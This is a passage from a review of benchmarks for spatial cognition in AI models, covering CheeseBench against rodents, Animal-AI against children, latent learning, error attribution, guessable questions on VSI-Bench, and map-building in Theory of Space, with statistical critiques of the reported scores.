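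The default view shows the whole apparatus from above as a grid of characters, with # for walls and an arrow for the model's position and heading. A second view shows only the area around the model, and a third is a rough perspective drawing made of characters. The model can step forward, turn left, turn right or stay put. It replies with up to eight actions at a time, and the program carries them out and returns a new grid and the reward. The model can look back at its last five exchanges, but it keeps older information only if it has written it in a 500-character notes field.

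### The scores

Six of the thirteen models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the parameters for anyone to run. The other seven are from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Subject | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 82.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.1 |
| Rodents (estimate) | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0 |
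| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (best open-weight model) | 68.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.6 |
| Random actions | 38.0 |

A program that acts at random scores 38.0%, so a subject can evidently pass many trials by wandering until it reaches the reward by chance.

Size did not explain the differences among the open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL scored 51.5% with 3 billion parameters, 68.0% with 7 billion, 64.7% with 32 billion and 58.5% with 72 billion. Bugaud suspects that the proprietary models score higher because of the training they receive after learning to predict text. That is plausible, but CheeseBench does not test it.

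The models differed most on the radial arm maze. No open-weight model succeeded in more than 10% of trials, while Opus 4.7 succeeded in every trial and Opus 4.6 in 90%. GPT-4.1, which mostly chose to stay put, never succeeded. Since the successful models had the same 500 characters of notes as the others, Bugaud concludes that neither the interface nor the basic architecture of language models prevents them from keeping track of visited arms.

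It is less clear that the maze tests memory for places. A model could do well by always taking the next arm round, and Bugaud describes no control for this, such as the doors that Zoladek and Roberts used with rats. A model can also keep a list in its notes of the arms it has visited, which a rat can't do.

The pattern reverses in the shuttle box. Most of the proprietary models succeeded in 10% to 40% of trials, and the best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 60%. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 95%. A much simpler program, which just records which action has worked in each situation, scored 100% here and 0% in the mazes. Bugaud suggests that the stronger models are slower to act when the rewards are confusing, and so run out of time. The interface can't fully explain the results, because the Qwen model used the same one. A subject that paces back and forth will also often be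 crossing when the signal comes, so a high score may require less learning than it seems to.

The average hides this weakness. Opus 4.7's 86.7% is 78 successes in 90 trials, ten for each test. If it was among the models that scored 10% to 40% on the shuttle box, it succeeded in 74 to 77 of the other 80 trials. It would then be well above the rodent estimates on the other eight tests combined, but well below the estimate on the shuttle box.

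### Where the rodent figures come from

No rats or mice took these tests, so Bugaud derived their success rates from published experiments on each task. Most of these experiments did not report a success rate, so Bugaud converted the measures they did report. For the water maze, for example, the measure was the length of the path mice swam to the platform. Bugaud used the shape of the learning curve to estimate that trained mice would have reached the platform within the step limit 85% of the time.

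Some of the other figures are even less like measurements of ordinary performance. The 80% for the delayed non-match test is the pass mark experimenters set for their rats. The 70% for the shuttle box comes from rats on a long-term exercise programme, while the sedentary rats scored only about 53%. The 90% for lever pressing represents the fifth session, although the mice needed 6.5 sessions on average to meet the experimenters' criterion.

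The Python Package Index page for the test's software, *CheeseBench*, lists the same nine percentages but attributes five of them to different papers. Two papers could lead to the same round number, but five such coincidences are unlikely unless the estimates are very loose. Bugaud calls them "order-of-magnitude reference points", which are too rough to show whether a model that scores eight points higher than a mouse is really better.

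The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in one respect, because it sets their average over all trials against estimates for rodents at the end of training. Rodents in the water maze had five sessions of five trials, whereas Opus 4.7 had only ten trials in each view. The models' averages include their first attempts, before they had identified the task. A rodent's average over all its trials would be lower than its score at the end.

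### A hidden platform in plain view

The Morris water maze tests whether a rat can remember the location of a platform it can't see. In CheeseBench, the platform appears in the grid as a symbol. Bugaud points this out and uses a program to show how much it matters. The program searches the text for a goal marker and takes the shortest route to it, and it succeeds in every water maze trial without learning anything.

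Nobody tells a language model that the symbol marks the goal, but once it has reached the symbol and received a reward, it only has to go there again. This makes the task close to the visible-platform trial, which does not test memory for places. The star maze has the same problem, because its hidden goal also became a visible marker.

The default view also makes the task easier by giving the model a complete map of the maze with its own position marked. A rat sees one stretch of corridor at a time and has to work out how the stretches fit together. SPACE's overhead formats were much stricter, showing only the few metres around the model. Two of Bugaud's three views do restrict what the model can see, but the headline scores don't depend on doing well in them.

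### Two calculations on the best score

Suppose for the moment that the rodent estimates were exact. Would 86.7% show that Opus 4.7 had beaten them? With only 90 trials behind the score, some of the difference could be luck. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For an observed proportion *p* in *n* trials, it runs between the two values of

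(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 78/90 and *n* = 90, this gives 85.2% plus or minus 7.0, or about 78% to 92%. The rodent figure of 78.9% lies inside the interval, but only just. The formula also treats all 90 trials as equally hard. When a subject nearly always passes some tests and usually fails another, its total varies less than the formula assumes, so a better interval might leave the rodent figure out. Luck in a single set of 90 trials is therefore a fairly weak objection.

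A stronger objection is that Bugaud selected the 90 trials by their results. Opus 4.7 took each test ten times in each of the three views, for 270 trials in total, but the average counts only the view with the most successes on each test. This raises the score even if the views make no difference, because the best of three sets of trials will usually be better than a typical set by chance.

A model that succeeds 80% of the time in each of three views would be expected to score about 90% in its best view, with ten trials per view. Its chance of passing all ten trials in a given view is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, so its chance of missing a perfect score is 89.3%. The chance of missing a perfect score in all three views is 0.893³, or 71.1%, which leaves a 28.9% chance that the best view shows ten successes. The same reasoning gives a 46.8% chance that the best view shows nine successes, 21.0% for eight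 and 3.3% for seven or fewer. The average is 9.01 out of ten.

The same calculation in reverse gives a true rate of about 76% for an expected score of 86.7%, slightly below the rodent estimate, if the model's true rate is the same on every test. The correction for Opus 4.7 depends on how its success varied between tests and views, and would be smaller for tests it almost always passes. If one view really suits a model better, part of the gain is real, but the rodent estimates received no such boost.

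Bugaud reports that counting only the overhead view lowers the scores by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points. This would put Opus 4.7 between about 72% and 82%, with the rodent figure in the middle of that range.

The best-of-three rule also inflates the proprietary models' scores more than those of the open-weight models, which typically had 50 trials per view. Scores vary less by chance in larger samples, so an open-weight model with a true rate of 80% would be expected to score only about 85%. The difference in sample size could explain some of the 19-point gap between Opus 4.7 and the best Qwen model, but not the gap on the radial arm maze.

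Opus 4.7's performance is still impressive. It worked out the aim of most of the tests from rewards alone and then achieved it reliably, which GPT-4.1 did not. But CheeseBench doesn't provide enough evidence to claim that Opus 4.7 matches rodents. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much stronger models, and Bugaud keeps a public leaderboard for new ones.

### How much depends on the interface

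Bugaud also varied the interface for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model scored 57.0% when it could look back at one exchange and 26.7% when it could look back at ten. It scored 51.9% when it could send four actions at a time but 20.0% with sixteen, presumably because it had to plan too far ahead without seeing the results. Telling it to reason step by step lowered its score from 46.7% to 31.9%, although the same kind of instruction had greatly helped GPT-4 on CogEval's questions about new doors.

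Bugaud concludes from the range of 20% to 57% that CheeseBench measures a model together with its interface, not the model alone. The conclusion is sound, but the range probably exaggerates the effect of the settings. Three runs that should have used identical default settings scored 31.1%, 45.9% and 46.7%. With 135 trials per run, chance would not usually produce a spread of more than 15 points, so something else must have differed between the runs. The comparison of one exchange with ten is therefore less reliable than it looks, though noise alone probably doesn't explain a gap of 30 points.

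Opus 4.7 took the tests with one set of default settings, whereas experimenters had spent decades adjusting mazes until rats could show what they knew. The model's true ability could therefore be higher than its score on the tests it failed, most likely on the shuttle box.

### Language models and children in the same arena

The Animal-AI environment avoids the main weakness of CheeseBench because different kinds of subjects can take exactly the same test. It is a simulated three-dimensional arena, 40 units on each side, in which the subject controls a ball one unit wide. Green and yellow balls serve as food, while red balls and red zones end the trial with a penalty. The reward falls slowly over time, so taking longer lowers the score.

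The environment was first used for a competition in 2019. More than 60 entrants submitted agents for testing on 900 unseen tasks, in ten levels of roughly increasing difficulty. At the first level, the agent only has to fetch food from an open arena. Later levels put food behind walls, turn off the lights partway through or require the agent to push a block to knock food off a ledge. In a separate study, 59 children aged six to ten played 40 of the tasks.

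In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave the same 40 tasks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three of the leading models of that year. A model received a picture from the ball's point of view and replied with short commands, such as turning 45 degrees or going forward ten units. It could also write down its reasoning before it moved. Each model tried every task three times.

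The models passed some tasks on the first two levels and very few on the later levels. The children did better on every level, although their range overlapped with the models' scores on four of the harder ones. No model did better than the ten best competition agents, which had trained in the arena. The children had only watched a two-minute video about the game.

To give the models something similar, Mecattaf and colleagues added an illustrated example of an expert playing a practice level and reran the first three levels. The example made no consistent difference. GPT-4o improved on the second and third levels, reaching the lower part of the children's range on the third, while Gemini got worse on both. Each level had only twelve trials, so a single trial shifts a score by about eight percentage points.

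These results show that the models of 2024 played the game badly, but it is harder to say how much of that was due to poor understanding of space. The children saw a continuous view and could adjust their movements at any moment, while a model saw only one picture after each command finished. A model that turned 180 degrees would therefore miss food that was visible at 90 degrees. The models also had at most 30 replies per task and started each task afresh, while the children could learn from one task to the next.

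The models often lined up almost correctly with the food and then just missed it. The prompt may partly explain this, because under its rules the model must turn until the food is in the centre of the picture but can't turn less than 25 degrees at a time. If the food is 20 units away and 10 degrees off centre, a ball that goes straight ahead misses it by about 3.5 units, several times the ball's own width. To make a correction that small, a model would have to turn too far and then part of the way back. A child with a joystick or keyboard could make the small turn directly.

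Despite the environment's name, no animal has a score on the 40 tasks, so models can be compared only with children. No newer language model appears to have been tested on them either. The models that steered a simulated humanoid to its goal in every navigation episode in 2026 would presumably do much better on the early levels, but it is unclear how they would compare with children on the later ones.

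### Latent learning in trained agents

CheeseBench and Animal-AI both reward the subject for what they measure. Latent learning, which Tolman studied in rats, happens without reward. In another latent learning experiment, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When they later returned hungry or thirsty, they hurried to whichever they needed.

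In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) built a version of this for artificial agents. Their mazes are grids of rooms connected by doors, with 20 objects in each maze. An agent sees only the 5 × 5 block of squares around it, and a cue tells it which object to go to. In each maze, the agent was trained to go to only 15 of the objects, though it passed the other five many times on the way. These five differed from maze to maze, so an agent might have learned to go to a particular object in one maze but not in another.

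They trained two kinds of agent. One learned by trial and error from images, and the other learned from text grids by imitating the best possible routes. Both also had to predict or reconstruct what they saw, so they could not do well in training by ignoring objects that were not goals.

The test for both was to go to an object that had never been a goal in that maze. The agents did far worse on this than on reaching a familiar goal from a new starting point. They sometimes found the object, but they could have done that by exploring. What they had seen on earlier trips helped them little once the goal changed.

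The researchers then gave agents records of earlier trips through the maze, both in training and in the test. Before an agent set off, a program placed several of these records in its input, including at least one that contained relevant information. These agents reached the held-out objects significantly more often, though still much less often than the familiar ones. In the text version, the researchers found that neither longer inputs nor larger training batches could explain most of the gain.

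Lampinen and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the information is in the agent's parameters or its input. Training adjusts the parameters so that the agent does the trained task well, so an agent trained to reach the blue pyramid doesn't also learn how to reach the red sphere beside the route. When the whole trip is in its input, the agent can find the sphere's location there and use it for a new purpose. They see the same pattern in language models. A model trained on a statement that one person is another's son often can't name the son's parent, but it can do so easily when the statement is in its input.

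Agents apparently had to learn how to use records before the records could help them with held-out objects. In the trial-and-error version, each training episode normally had five goals in the same maze, so remembering what it saw on the way to the first goal could help an agent reach the fourth. When agents with records trained on single-goal episodes instead, they did well on familiar objects but failed on the held-out ones.

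The result is a good reason to doubt that training by itself produces the kind of latent learning that Tolman's rats showed. The researchers trained these agents from scratch in a small family of mazes, so this was not a test of frontier models. The agents' memory was also unrealistically good, because the researchers' program always supplied a relevant trip, whereas a rat has to recall the right experience by itself.

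A frontier model that explores a maze within a single conversation is more like the agents with records, as long as its earlier steps are still in its input. CheeseBench keeps only the last five exchanges, so a model could show latent learning there only if it had used some of its 500 characters to write down the location of something it did not yet need.

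## Whether scores reflect spatial reasoning, perception or other cues

A model may get a spatial question wrong because it misread the picture, or because it read the picture correctly but reasoned badly. It may also get the question right without working out the layout, by using a non-spatial cue such as the platform symbol that CheeseBench leaves visible. The gap between text and image scores in SPACE suggested that models have trouble reading images, and later experiments test these explanations more directly.

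### How often models misread the picture

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that people find easy but that at least one model had got wrong. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google team asked 18 models every question six times and used Claude Fable 5.2 to classify the mistakes. It attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. When a second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, did the classification, the figure was 72%.

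Extra reasoning also helped much less with pictures than with text. The test's main score gives a model credit for a group of four similar questions only if it answers all four correctly on four attempts each. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its score on mathematical and rule-following questions rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. Its score on vision questions rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%, despite plenty of room to improve. If the model had seen the pictures correctly but reasoned carelessly, extra reasoning should have helped more.

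The 73% is less informative about the best models, because GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, while the two weakest models produced about a third of the failures. The share also depends on the choice of questions, 58% of which include an image.

A bigger difficulty is that perceiving where things are is itself part of spatial cognition. In the largest group of perception errors, 31% of all wrong answers, a model misjudges a position, direction or path in an image. These errors therefore don't show that its spatial ability is intact.

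Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Thinking in Space*. They examined 163 of its mistakes on VSI-Bench, their set of questions about videos of real interiors, and attributed about 71% to spatial reasoning. But they classed mistakes about distance, direction and size as reasoning errors, and counted only unrecognised or misidentified objects as perception errors. If Kelly and colleagues had classed position errors as reasoning errors too, their share of perception errors would have been 42% instead of 73%. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from how the two teams classified errors, though they also tested different models on different questions.

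### Facts that models report but do not use

An experimenter can avoid the problem of labels by giving the model the information it seems to lack and checking whether it then succeeds. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, did this by asking about the same scene in three separate requests:

- **Starting fact.** The model looks at the images and reports something about them, such as the number of chairs.
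- **Full task.** It looks at the images, reads a description of two successive changes, and gives the final result.
- **Full task with help.** It gets the same images and changes, but the prompt also states the correct starting fact.

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B reported the starting fact correctly in 100 of 160 cases, but then failed the full task in 50 of those 100. Stating the fact in the prompt corrected all 50. In these cases, the model could see the starting fact but didn't use it when the task required it. It is unlikely to have misread the images, because it had just reported the same facts correctly. It could also work through the changes, since it made no mistakes when the whole problem was given in symbols.

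The 4-billion-parameter version failed 64 of 104 such cases, and stating the fact corrected only 35 of them. The 27-billion-parameter version failed 11 of 96, and stating the fact corrected all 11. The problem seems to shrink in larger models, but these 160 cases were about counting objects, which is only loosely a spatial task.

The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, did worse on a more spatial task. Zhang and Lu used 47 scenes in which the model had to say how the relation between two objects, such as one being behind the other, changes when the coordinates change. The model reported the original relation correctly in 41 scenes but the transformed one in only 4, so in at least 37 scenes it got the original right and the transformed one wrong. When the prompt stated the original relation, it got the transformed one right in all 47 scenes. When the prompt included the original relation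 but labelled it irrelevant, it got 14 right, so the presence of the right word alone did not explain the improvement.

Zhang and Lu turned off the models' thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. With thinking on, a model could write "the plant is behind the cabinet" before applying the changes, giving itself much of the help that the researchers provided. The experiment is good evidence that small models can fail to use what they see when they answer immediately, but much weaker evidence about frontier models that reason first. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 58.4% and 56.6% on the general benchmark but were not included in the three-way comparison.

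Yang and colleagues had tried a similar intervention with whole layouts. When shown a video, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly chose which of several objects was closest to another 46% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 56% when it first drew its own map on a grid, and to between 66% and 78%, depending on grid size, when the researchers gave it the correct map. Poor maps evidently caused a large share of its errors, but it still got at least a fifth of the questions wrong with an accurate one.

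### A tool that does the rotating

Mental rotation may seem to test only spatial reasoning, since the shapes are simple and in full view. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (Hayashi and Hirata, 2026) used problems that show a stack of cubes and three alternatives, one of which cannot be made by rotating the original. GPT-5.2 solved 20 of 40 problems (50%), compared with the 33% expected from guessing. With so few problems, its true rate could be from about 35% to 65%. People scored about 79% in the study that introduced the task.

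Hayashi and Hirata gave GPT-5.2 a program that rotated objects for it. The model could send a command such as "left:30" and receive a picture of the object after that rotation, any number of times. Its accuracy over ten runs was between 50% and 62.5%, so the tool helped little if at all. It should have helped more if the model's only difficulty was mentally rotating objects. The newer GPT-5.4 did slightly worse, at 45% to 52%.

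Accuracy rose to between 85% and 97.5% when the tool also had a reset command that put every object into a standard position, so that two matching stacks looked exactly the same. GPT-5.2 could therefore interpret the question and compare two pictures, but it could not turn one view into the other.

A simpler test suggests why. The researchers showed GPT-5.2 an object before and after a 15-degree rotation and asked which way it had turned. The model correctly identified one direction out of six. It answered "right" four times, so the correct answer may have been luck.

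Hayashi and Hirata conclude that the model lacks basic perceptual abilities, such as seeing two pictures as one object in motion. The 15-degree test supports this conclusion, although it had only one trial per direction. The tool experiment is more ambiguous, because choosing the next rotation takes planning as well as perception. The basic design of these models doesn't seem to rule out such abilities. VGGT, a network with the same general architecture but trained to recover camera positions, correctly aligned 41 of 80 pairs of views, compared with 14 for the language model with the rotation tool. GPT-6 Astra came out after these experiments, so the results don't show whether the newest models still have the problem.

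### Answering with a drawing

A model might also see and reason correctly but be unable to put its answer into words. People usually point to a place or sketch a route instead of listing coordinates. *Show, Don't Tell* therefore let image-generating models answer spatial questions by drawing. Depending on the task, a model might mark an object, shade a scene by depth or trace a path. For most tasks, a program converted the drawing into an answer, which was scored the same way as a written one.

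The test has 470 questions across 14 tasks. OpenAI's GPT Image 2, the best model at answering by drawing, scored 54.5. GPT-5.4, the best at answering in words, scored 61.0, and people scored 87.8. Of the drawings that failed, 88% gave a readable but wrong answer. Having to answer in words is therefore not the main reason the models trail people.

Testing models with answers in words may still miss some ability on particular questions. GPT Image 2 solved 71 of the 192 questions that GPT-5.4 missed, or 37%, so at least one of the two models solved 349 of the 470 questions, about 74%. But a second attempt in words would also have solved some of the 192, because even a random guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. The two models also differ in many ways besides how they answer.

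SenseNova-Vision-7B-MoT, a smaller model, allows a cleaner comparison because it can answer in words or by drawing. Overall, it scored 46.8 in words and 32.7 with drawings, but it scored 50 points higher on judging depth when it drew. The written format seems to have hidden the model's ability to judge depth, but not a general spatial ability.

Language may also limit how a model reasons, because some things are hard to refer to in words. *Where and Why Is Grounded Reasoning Useful?* (Yan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduced BrickVision, a test with unlabelled objects in irregular places, where the model answers by giving points in the image. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 15.5%, but GPT-6 Astra scored 68.7%. A low score on such a test can reflect difficulty keeping track of one object among many, and at least one recent model is much better at this.

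### Answering without looking

High scores need the same scrutiny. VSI-Bench contains more than 5,000 questions about videos of homes, offices, laboratories and factories. Its eight tasks are counting objects, ordering them by first appearance, comparing distances, judging directions, planning routes, and estimating object size, room size and the distance between two objects. People averaged 79%, which was 33 points higher than the best model of 2024. Models came closest to people on the three estimation tasks.

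A model can also do well on those tasks by making an educated guess. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 centimetres in their longest dimension, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 centimetres, so anyone who knows the usual size of a dishwasher can answer without the video. More than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". The human-level size estimates that Cai and colleagues reported for GPT-5 could likewise rely heavily on general knowledge about objects.

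Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured how much a model could learn from such patterns. They divided the questions into five parts, trained Qwen2-7B, a text-only model, on the questions and answers in four, and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until they had covered every question. The model never saw a video, but training raised its score from 24.7 to 42.7.

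Developers don't normally train a model on the answers to a test, so Brown and colleagues also ran a more realistic experiment. They generated 10,000 questions about other rooms from the same templates and used them to train LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that takes video as input. They then removed the 2,768 of the test's 5,130 questions that were easiest to guess, and scored the model again on the rest.

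| LLaVA-Video-7B | All questions, with video | All questions, no video | Remaining questions, with video | Remaining questions, no video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.7 | 25.9 | 31.3 | 20.3 |
| After training | 57.1 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 32.0 |

Training raised the model's score with video by 20.4 points, from 36.7 to 57.1, and its score without video by 18.8 points, to 44.7. The trained model did better without the video than the untrained model had done with it. The model had mostly become better at guessing, but someone who saw only the scores with video would probably conclude that it had become much better at understanding rooms.

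After the filters removed questions, the trained model's score fell by 12.7 points without video but only 8.4 with it. The advantage from watching the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas it stayed at 12.4 on average when the researchers removed the same number of questions at random. The filters had therefore found the questions that the model could answer by guessing. They also removed 86% of the medium-difficulty direction questions but only 2% of the easy ones, so the scores before and after are not strictly comparable. The model still scored 32.0 without video, so a good deal of guessing is still possible.

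Frontier models may not have learned these patterns, but a rising score on a template-based test is still weak evidence of spatial ability unless the same model is also tested without the video. Guessing can't explain every result, though. Models still show consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 easy visual questions designed so that neither the wording nor general knowledge gives away the answer.

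### A worked example: the size of a room

One VSI-Bench task is to estimate the size of the room in square metres. The question is worded the same way for every video, so a model that can't see the video can't tell one room from another. Its best strategy is to give the same typical size every time.

The scoring rule gives partial credit for close answers. For a true size *y* and an answer *ŷ*, the relative error is |*ŷ* − *y*| / *y*. The answer earns a tenth of a point for each of ten tolerances (50%, 45% and so on down to 5%) that is larger than this error.

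Suppose a typical room is 20 square metres and the model always answers 20. For a room of 24 square metres, the error is 4/24, or 16.7%. That is smaller than seven of the tolerances (50% down to 20%), so the model scores 0.7. For a room of 16 square metres, the error is 25% and the score is 0.5. The model averages 0.6 out of 1 on these two rooms without having seen either.

An experimenter could expose this strategy by showing the model two simulated videos of a bedroom with the same furniture but the walls moved, so that the floor area is 10 square metres in one and 40 in the other. An answer of 20 square metres would be off by 100% for the small room and 50% for the large one, and would score zero on both.

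No other fixed answer would score on both rooms, because it would have to be below 15 for the small room and above 20 for the large one. The same is true of any pair in which the larger room has at least three times the area of the smaller. Keeping the furniture the same also matters, because otherwise a model that recognised a bedroom from a single frame could guess the usual size of a bedroom.

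Brown and colleagues removed 88 of the 288 room-size questions from their revised set. They also suggest asking about kinds of objects that vary in size. Ceiling lights are much better for this than dishwashers, because they average 71.8 centimetres with a standard deviation of 55.8.

### Whether the stated reasoning supports the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning, which may help to tell a real solution from a guess. In *SpatialChain*, Sousa, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) compared this reasoning with the contents of the picture. They gave nine models 899 questions about photographs, nearly all yes-or-no, whose answers depended on where things were relative to each other. For each photograph, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged how well each model's reasoning matched a list of the objects and relations that people had identified.

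Four of the nine models answered about 79% to 81% of the questions correctly, but the judge rated the reasoning behind 39% to 58% of their correct answers as poorly grounded in the scene. The highest share was for InternVL3.5-4B, which had an accuracy of 81.3%. Some models also leaned towards "yes". Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was both the judge and one of the nine models, correctly answered 87.6% of the questions with the answer "yes" and 66.6% of those with the answer "no". One would expect this pattern from a model that sometimes assumes the usual arrangement, such as a cup on a table, instead of checking the scene.

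Sousa and colleagues treat poorly grounded reasoning as a sign that the model may have used a cue in the language, but a model can also detect the right relation and describe it badly or hardly at all. Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations were only about a third as long as the reference explanations, and the judge's "poor" category includes reasoning that mostly restates the question. The percentages are rough because human raters agreed only moderately with each other about which reasoning was faithful (a correlation of 0.44), and the judge's ratings correlated with theirs about as strongly (0.49).

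Changing the reasoning while the model is writing it is a stronger test. Yan and colleagues studied models that write down objects' coordinates as they reason. Each time a model produced a coordinate, the researchers replaced it with a random one and let the model continue. If the model had been using its coordinates, its accuracy should have dropped sharply. On two spatial reasoning benchmarks, the accuracy of four existing open models changed by less than one percentage point. On a counting test, two of the four lost about three points.

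Those models' coordinates evidently contributed very little to their spatial answers. The models could see the image throughout, so the answers could still have come from it. Ruling out guessing requires a test that removes or alters the image, even when the written reasoning looks convincing.

The table lists the main rival explanations for a score on a spatial test and a control that would separate each from the others.

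| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The model misread the picture | Ask about the relevant facts separately, then state them in the prompt and repeat the task |
| It saw the facts but did not use them | Look at cases where it reports the facts correctly but fails the task, and check whether stating them corrects the failure |
| It could not express the answer in words | Have the same model answer by drawing or pointing, and compare this with a second attempt in words |
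| It learned patterns in the questions | Remove the picture or video, and train a text-only model on some of the questions to see how well it guesses the rest |
| It relied on typical sizes or arrangements | Pair scenes that have the same contents but different correct answers |
| Its written reasoning played no part in the answer | Alter the reasoning as the model writes it and see whether the answer changes |

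## Whether models can explore a space and keep an accurate map of it

A rat in an unfamiliar maze chooses where to go and look, keeps track of what it can no longer see, and changes its expectations when an experimenter moves the food. Most spatial tests for models require little of this. SPACE begins with a recorded tour, and Blueprint-Bench 2 supplies all the photographs of an apartment. A model could do well on tests like these and still be a poor explorer, because it doesn't have to choose what to look at.

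### Exploring rooms one view at a time

*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, February 2026) tests whether a model can build a map by exploring, revise it when things move, and use it to answer questions. The study covers models from late 2025.

A program generates a different floor plan from each random seed. The standard plan has three connected rooms of 6 × 6 squares, with four objects in each. The model is told the number of rooms and the names of the 12 objects, and starts at a random spot. It can make quarter turns, go straight to any object in view, or observe the 90 degrees in front of it. It stops when it decides that it has seen enough, or after 20 steps.

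In the text version, the model might read that a chair is to the front left and near, where "near" means up to two squares away. In the image version, it sees pictures rendered from the same layouts. Reference pictures help the model judge distances and recognise the front of each object.

The model then answers nine kinds of questions, none of them multiple-choice. One asks for the direction and distance from one object to another. Another asks the model to imagine turning in a full circle with the walls removed and to list the objects in the order it would face them.

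Each model also answered the questions without exploring, using observations that a simple program had collected. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Subject | Text, observations supplied | Text, own exploration | Images, observations supplied | Images, own exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.4 | 72.0 | 57.1 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5 | 81.5 | 60.5 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.6 | 65.9 | 43.1 | 29.6 |
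| People | not tested | 86.7 | not tested | 96.4 |

The human scores come from three people who explored five layouts in each format. That is too few for a precise baseline, but people's 39-point lead over the best model with images is too large to be due to chance. With text, Gemini 3 Pro came within about five points of the human score. Every model did worse with images than with text, while people did better.

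### What exploring for oneself costs

All three models scored lower when they explored for themselves, but the text columns overstate the drop because the program that collected the text observations kept choosing the view that would best narrow down where the objects could be. With observations from a simpler program, which turns in a full circle in each room and takes about nine steps, GPT-5.2 scored 83.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 86.7%. When GPT-5.2 explored for itself, it took more steps, 11.4 on average, and still scored 12 points lower.

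GPT-5.2 tended to head for each new door as soon as it saw it. Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work describes models "leaving rooms partially explored" in this way. Gemini 3 Pro usually looked all around before moving on, much as the simple program does, and lost only three to five points. It was also better at identifying which parts of a floor plan it had not yet seen.

Zhang and colleagues report that models lose more points from exploring as the number of rooms grows. This held for GPT-5.2 with both text and images and for Gemini 3 Pro with images, but in text Gemini 3 Pro's loss shrank from 6.1 points with two rooms to 3.5 with four. Poor exploration therefore looks more like a weakness of particular models than a general limit.

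These results are compatible with Held and Hein's experiment, in which the kittens that moved for themselves did better. Held and Hein arranged for both kittens to see much the same things, whereas the program here usually collected better observations than the model did. The experiment with models therefore measures how well a model chooses what to look at, but does not show whether choosing helps it learn.

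### Maps that shift from step to step

At every step the researchers also asked the model to write down its map, with coordinates and a facing direction for each object it had seen. They scored positions by multiplying the share of objects on the map by *e* to the power −*E*/*L*, where *E* is the typical position error and *L* is the typical distance of the objects from the starting point. A map that places 9 of the 12 objects perfectly and omits the others scores 75%. A map with all 12 and a typical error of *L*/5 scores 82%.

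Working from images, GPT-5.2 placed objects with 72.4% accuracy when it first saw them, but its final maps scored 42.0%. Gemini 3 Pro's scores fell from 68.5% to 62.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models overwrote correct entries with wrong ones. But GPT-5.2 also left areas unexplored, and every missing object lowers the final score, which probably explains part of its drop.

Another measure supports their conclusion more directly. For each object already on the map, the researchers checked whether the model's estimate of its position was at least as accurate as at the previous step. With images, GPT-5.2 passed 56.4% of these checks and Gemini 3 Pro passed 62.0%. A model that kept its earlier entries unchanged would pass every check, while one that guessed each position again at every step, with the same typical error, would pass about half. Both models scored closer to the level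 expected from guessing again than to the level expected from keeping the map.

However, the written map is only a rough guide to the spatial information a model has, and some of the instability may come from writing the map down. When the researchers supplied the true map, both models answered about 95% of the questions correctly, so they could use a good map. When the models had to write their own map before answering, they did slightly worse than when they answered directly. The accuracy of the written maps also correlated only moderately with scores on the questions (0.42 to 0.65).

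### When objects move

To test whether the model could revise its map, the researchers moved or turned four objects after it had finished exploring. The model kept the record of its first visit, looked around again and reported what had changed. Its F1 score falls when it misses a change or reports one that did not happen.

In text, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 98% or higher. With images, GPT-5.2 scored 68.0% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 82.5% for objects that had moved, but only 14.3% and 23.9% for objects that had turned. GPT-5.2 took about six more steps after it had seen the last changed object.

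Zhang and colleagues call the main problem "belief inertia", the tendency to stick to an outdated map. For an object that has moved, they measure whether the remaining error in the model's map points back towards the old position. The score averages around 0 if the errors have no such bias, and it is 100 if the model leaves the object exactly where it was. With images, GPT-5.2 scored 34.7 and Gemini 3 Pro 14.4, compared with 12.5 and 5.7 in text. For an object that has turned, the researchers count how often the model kept the old facing direction. With images, GPT-5.2 did so 68.9% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 51.1%.

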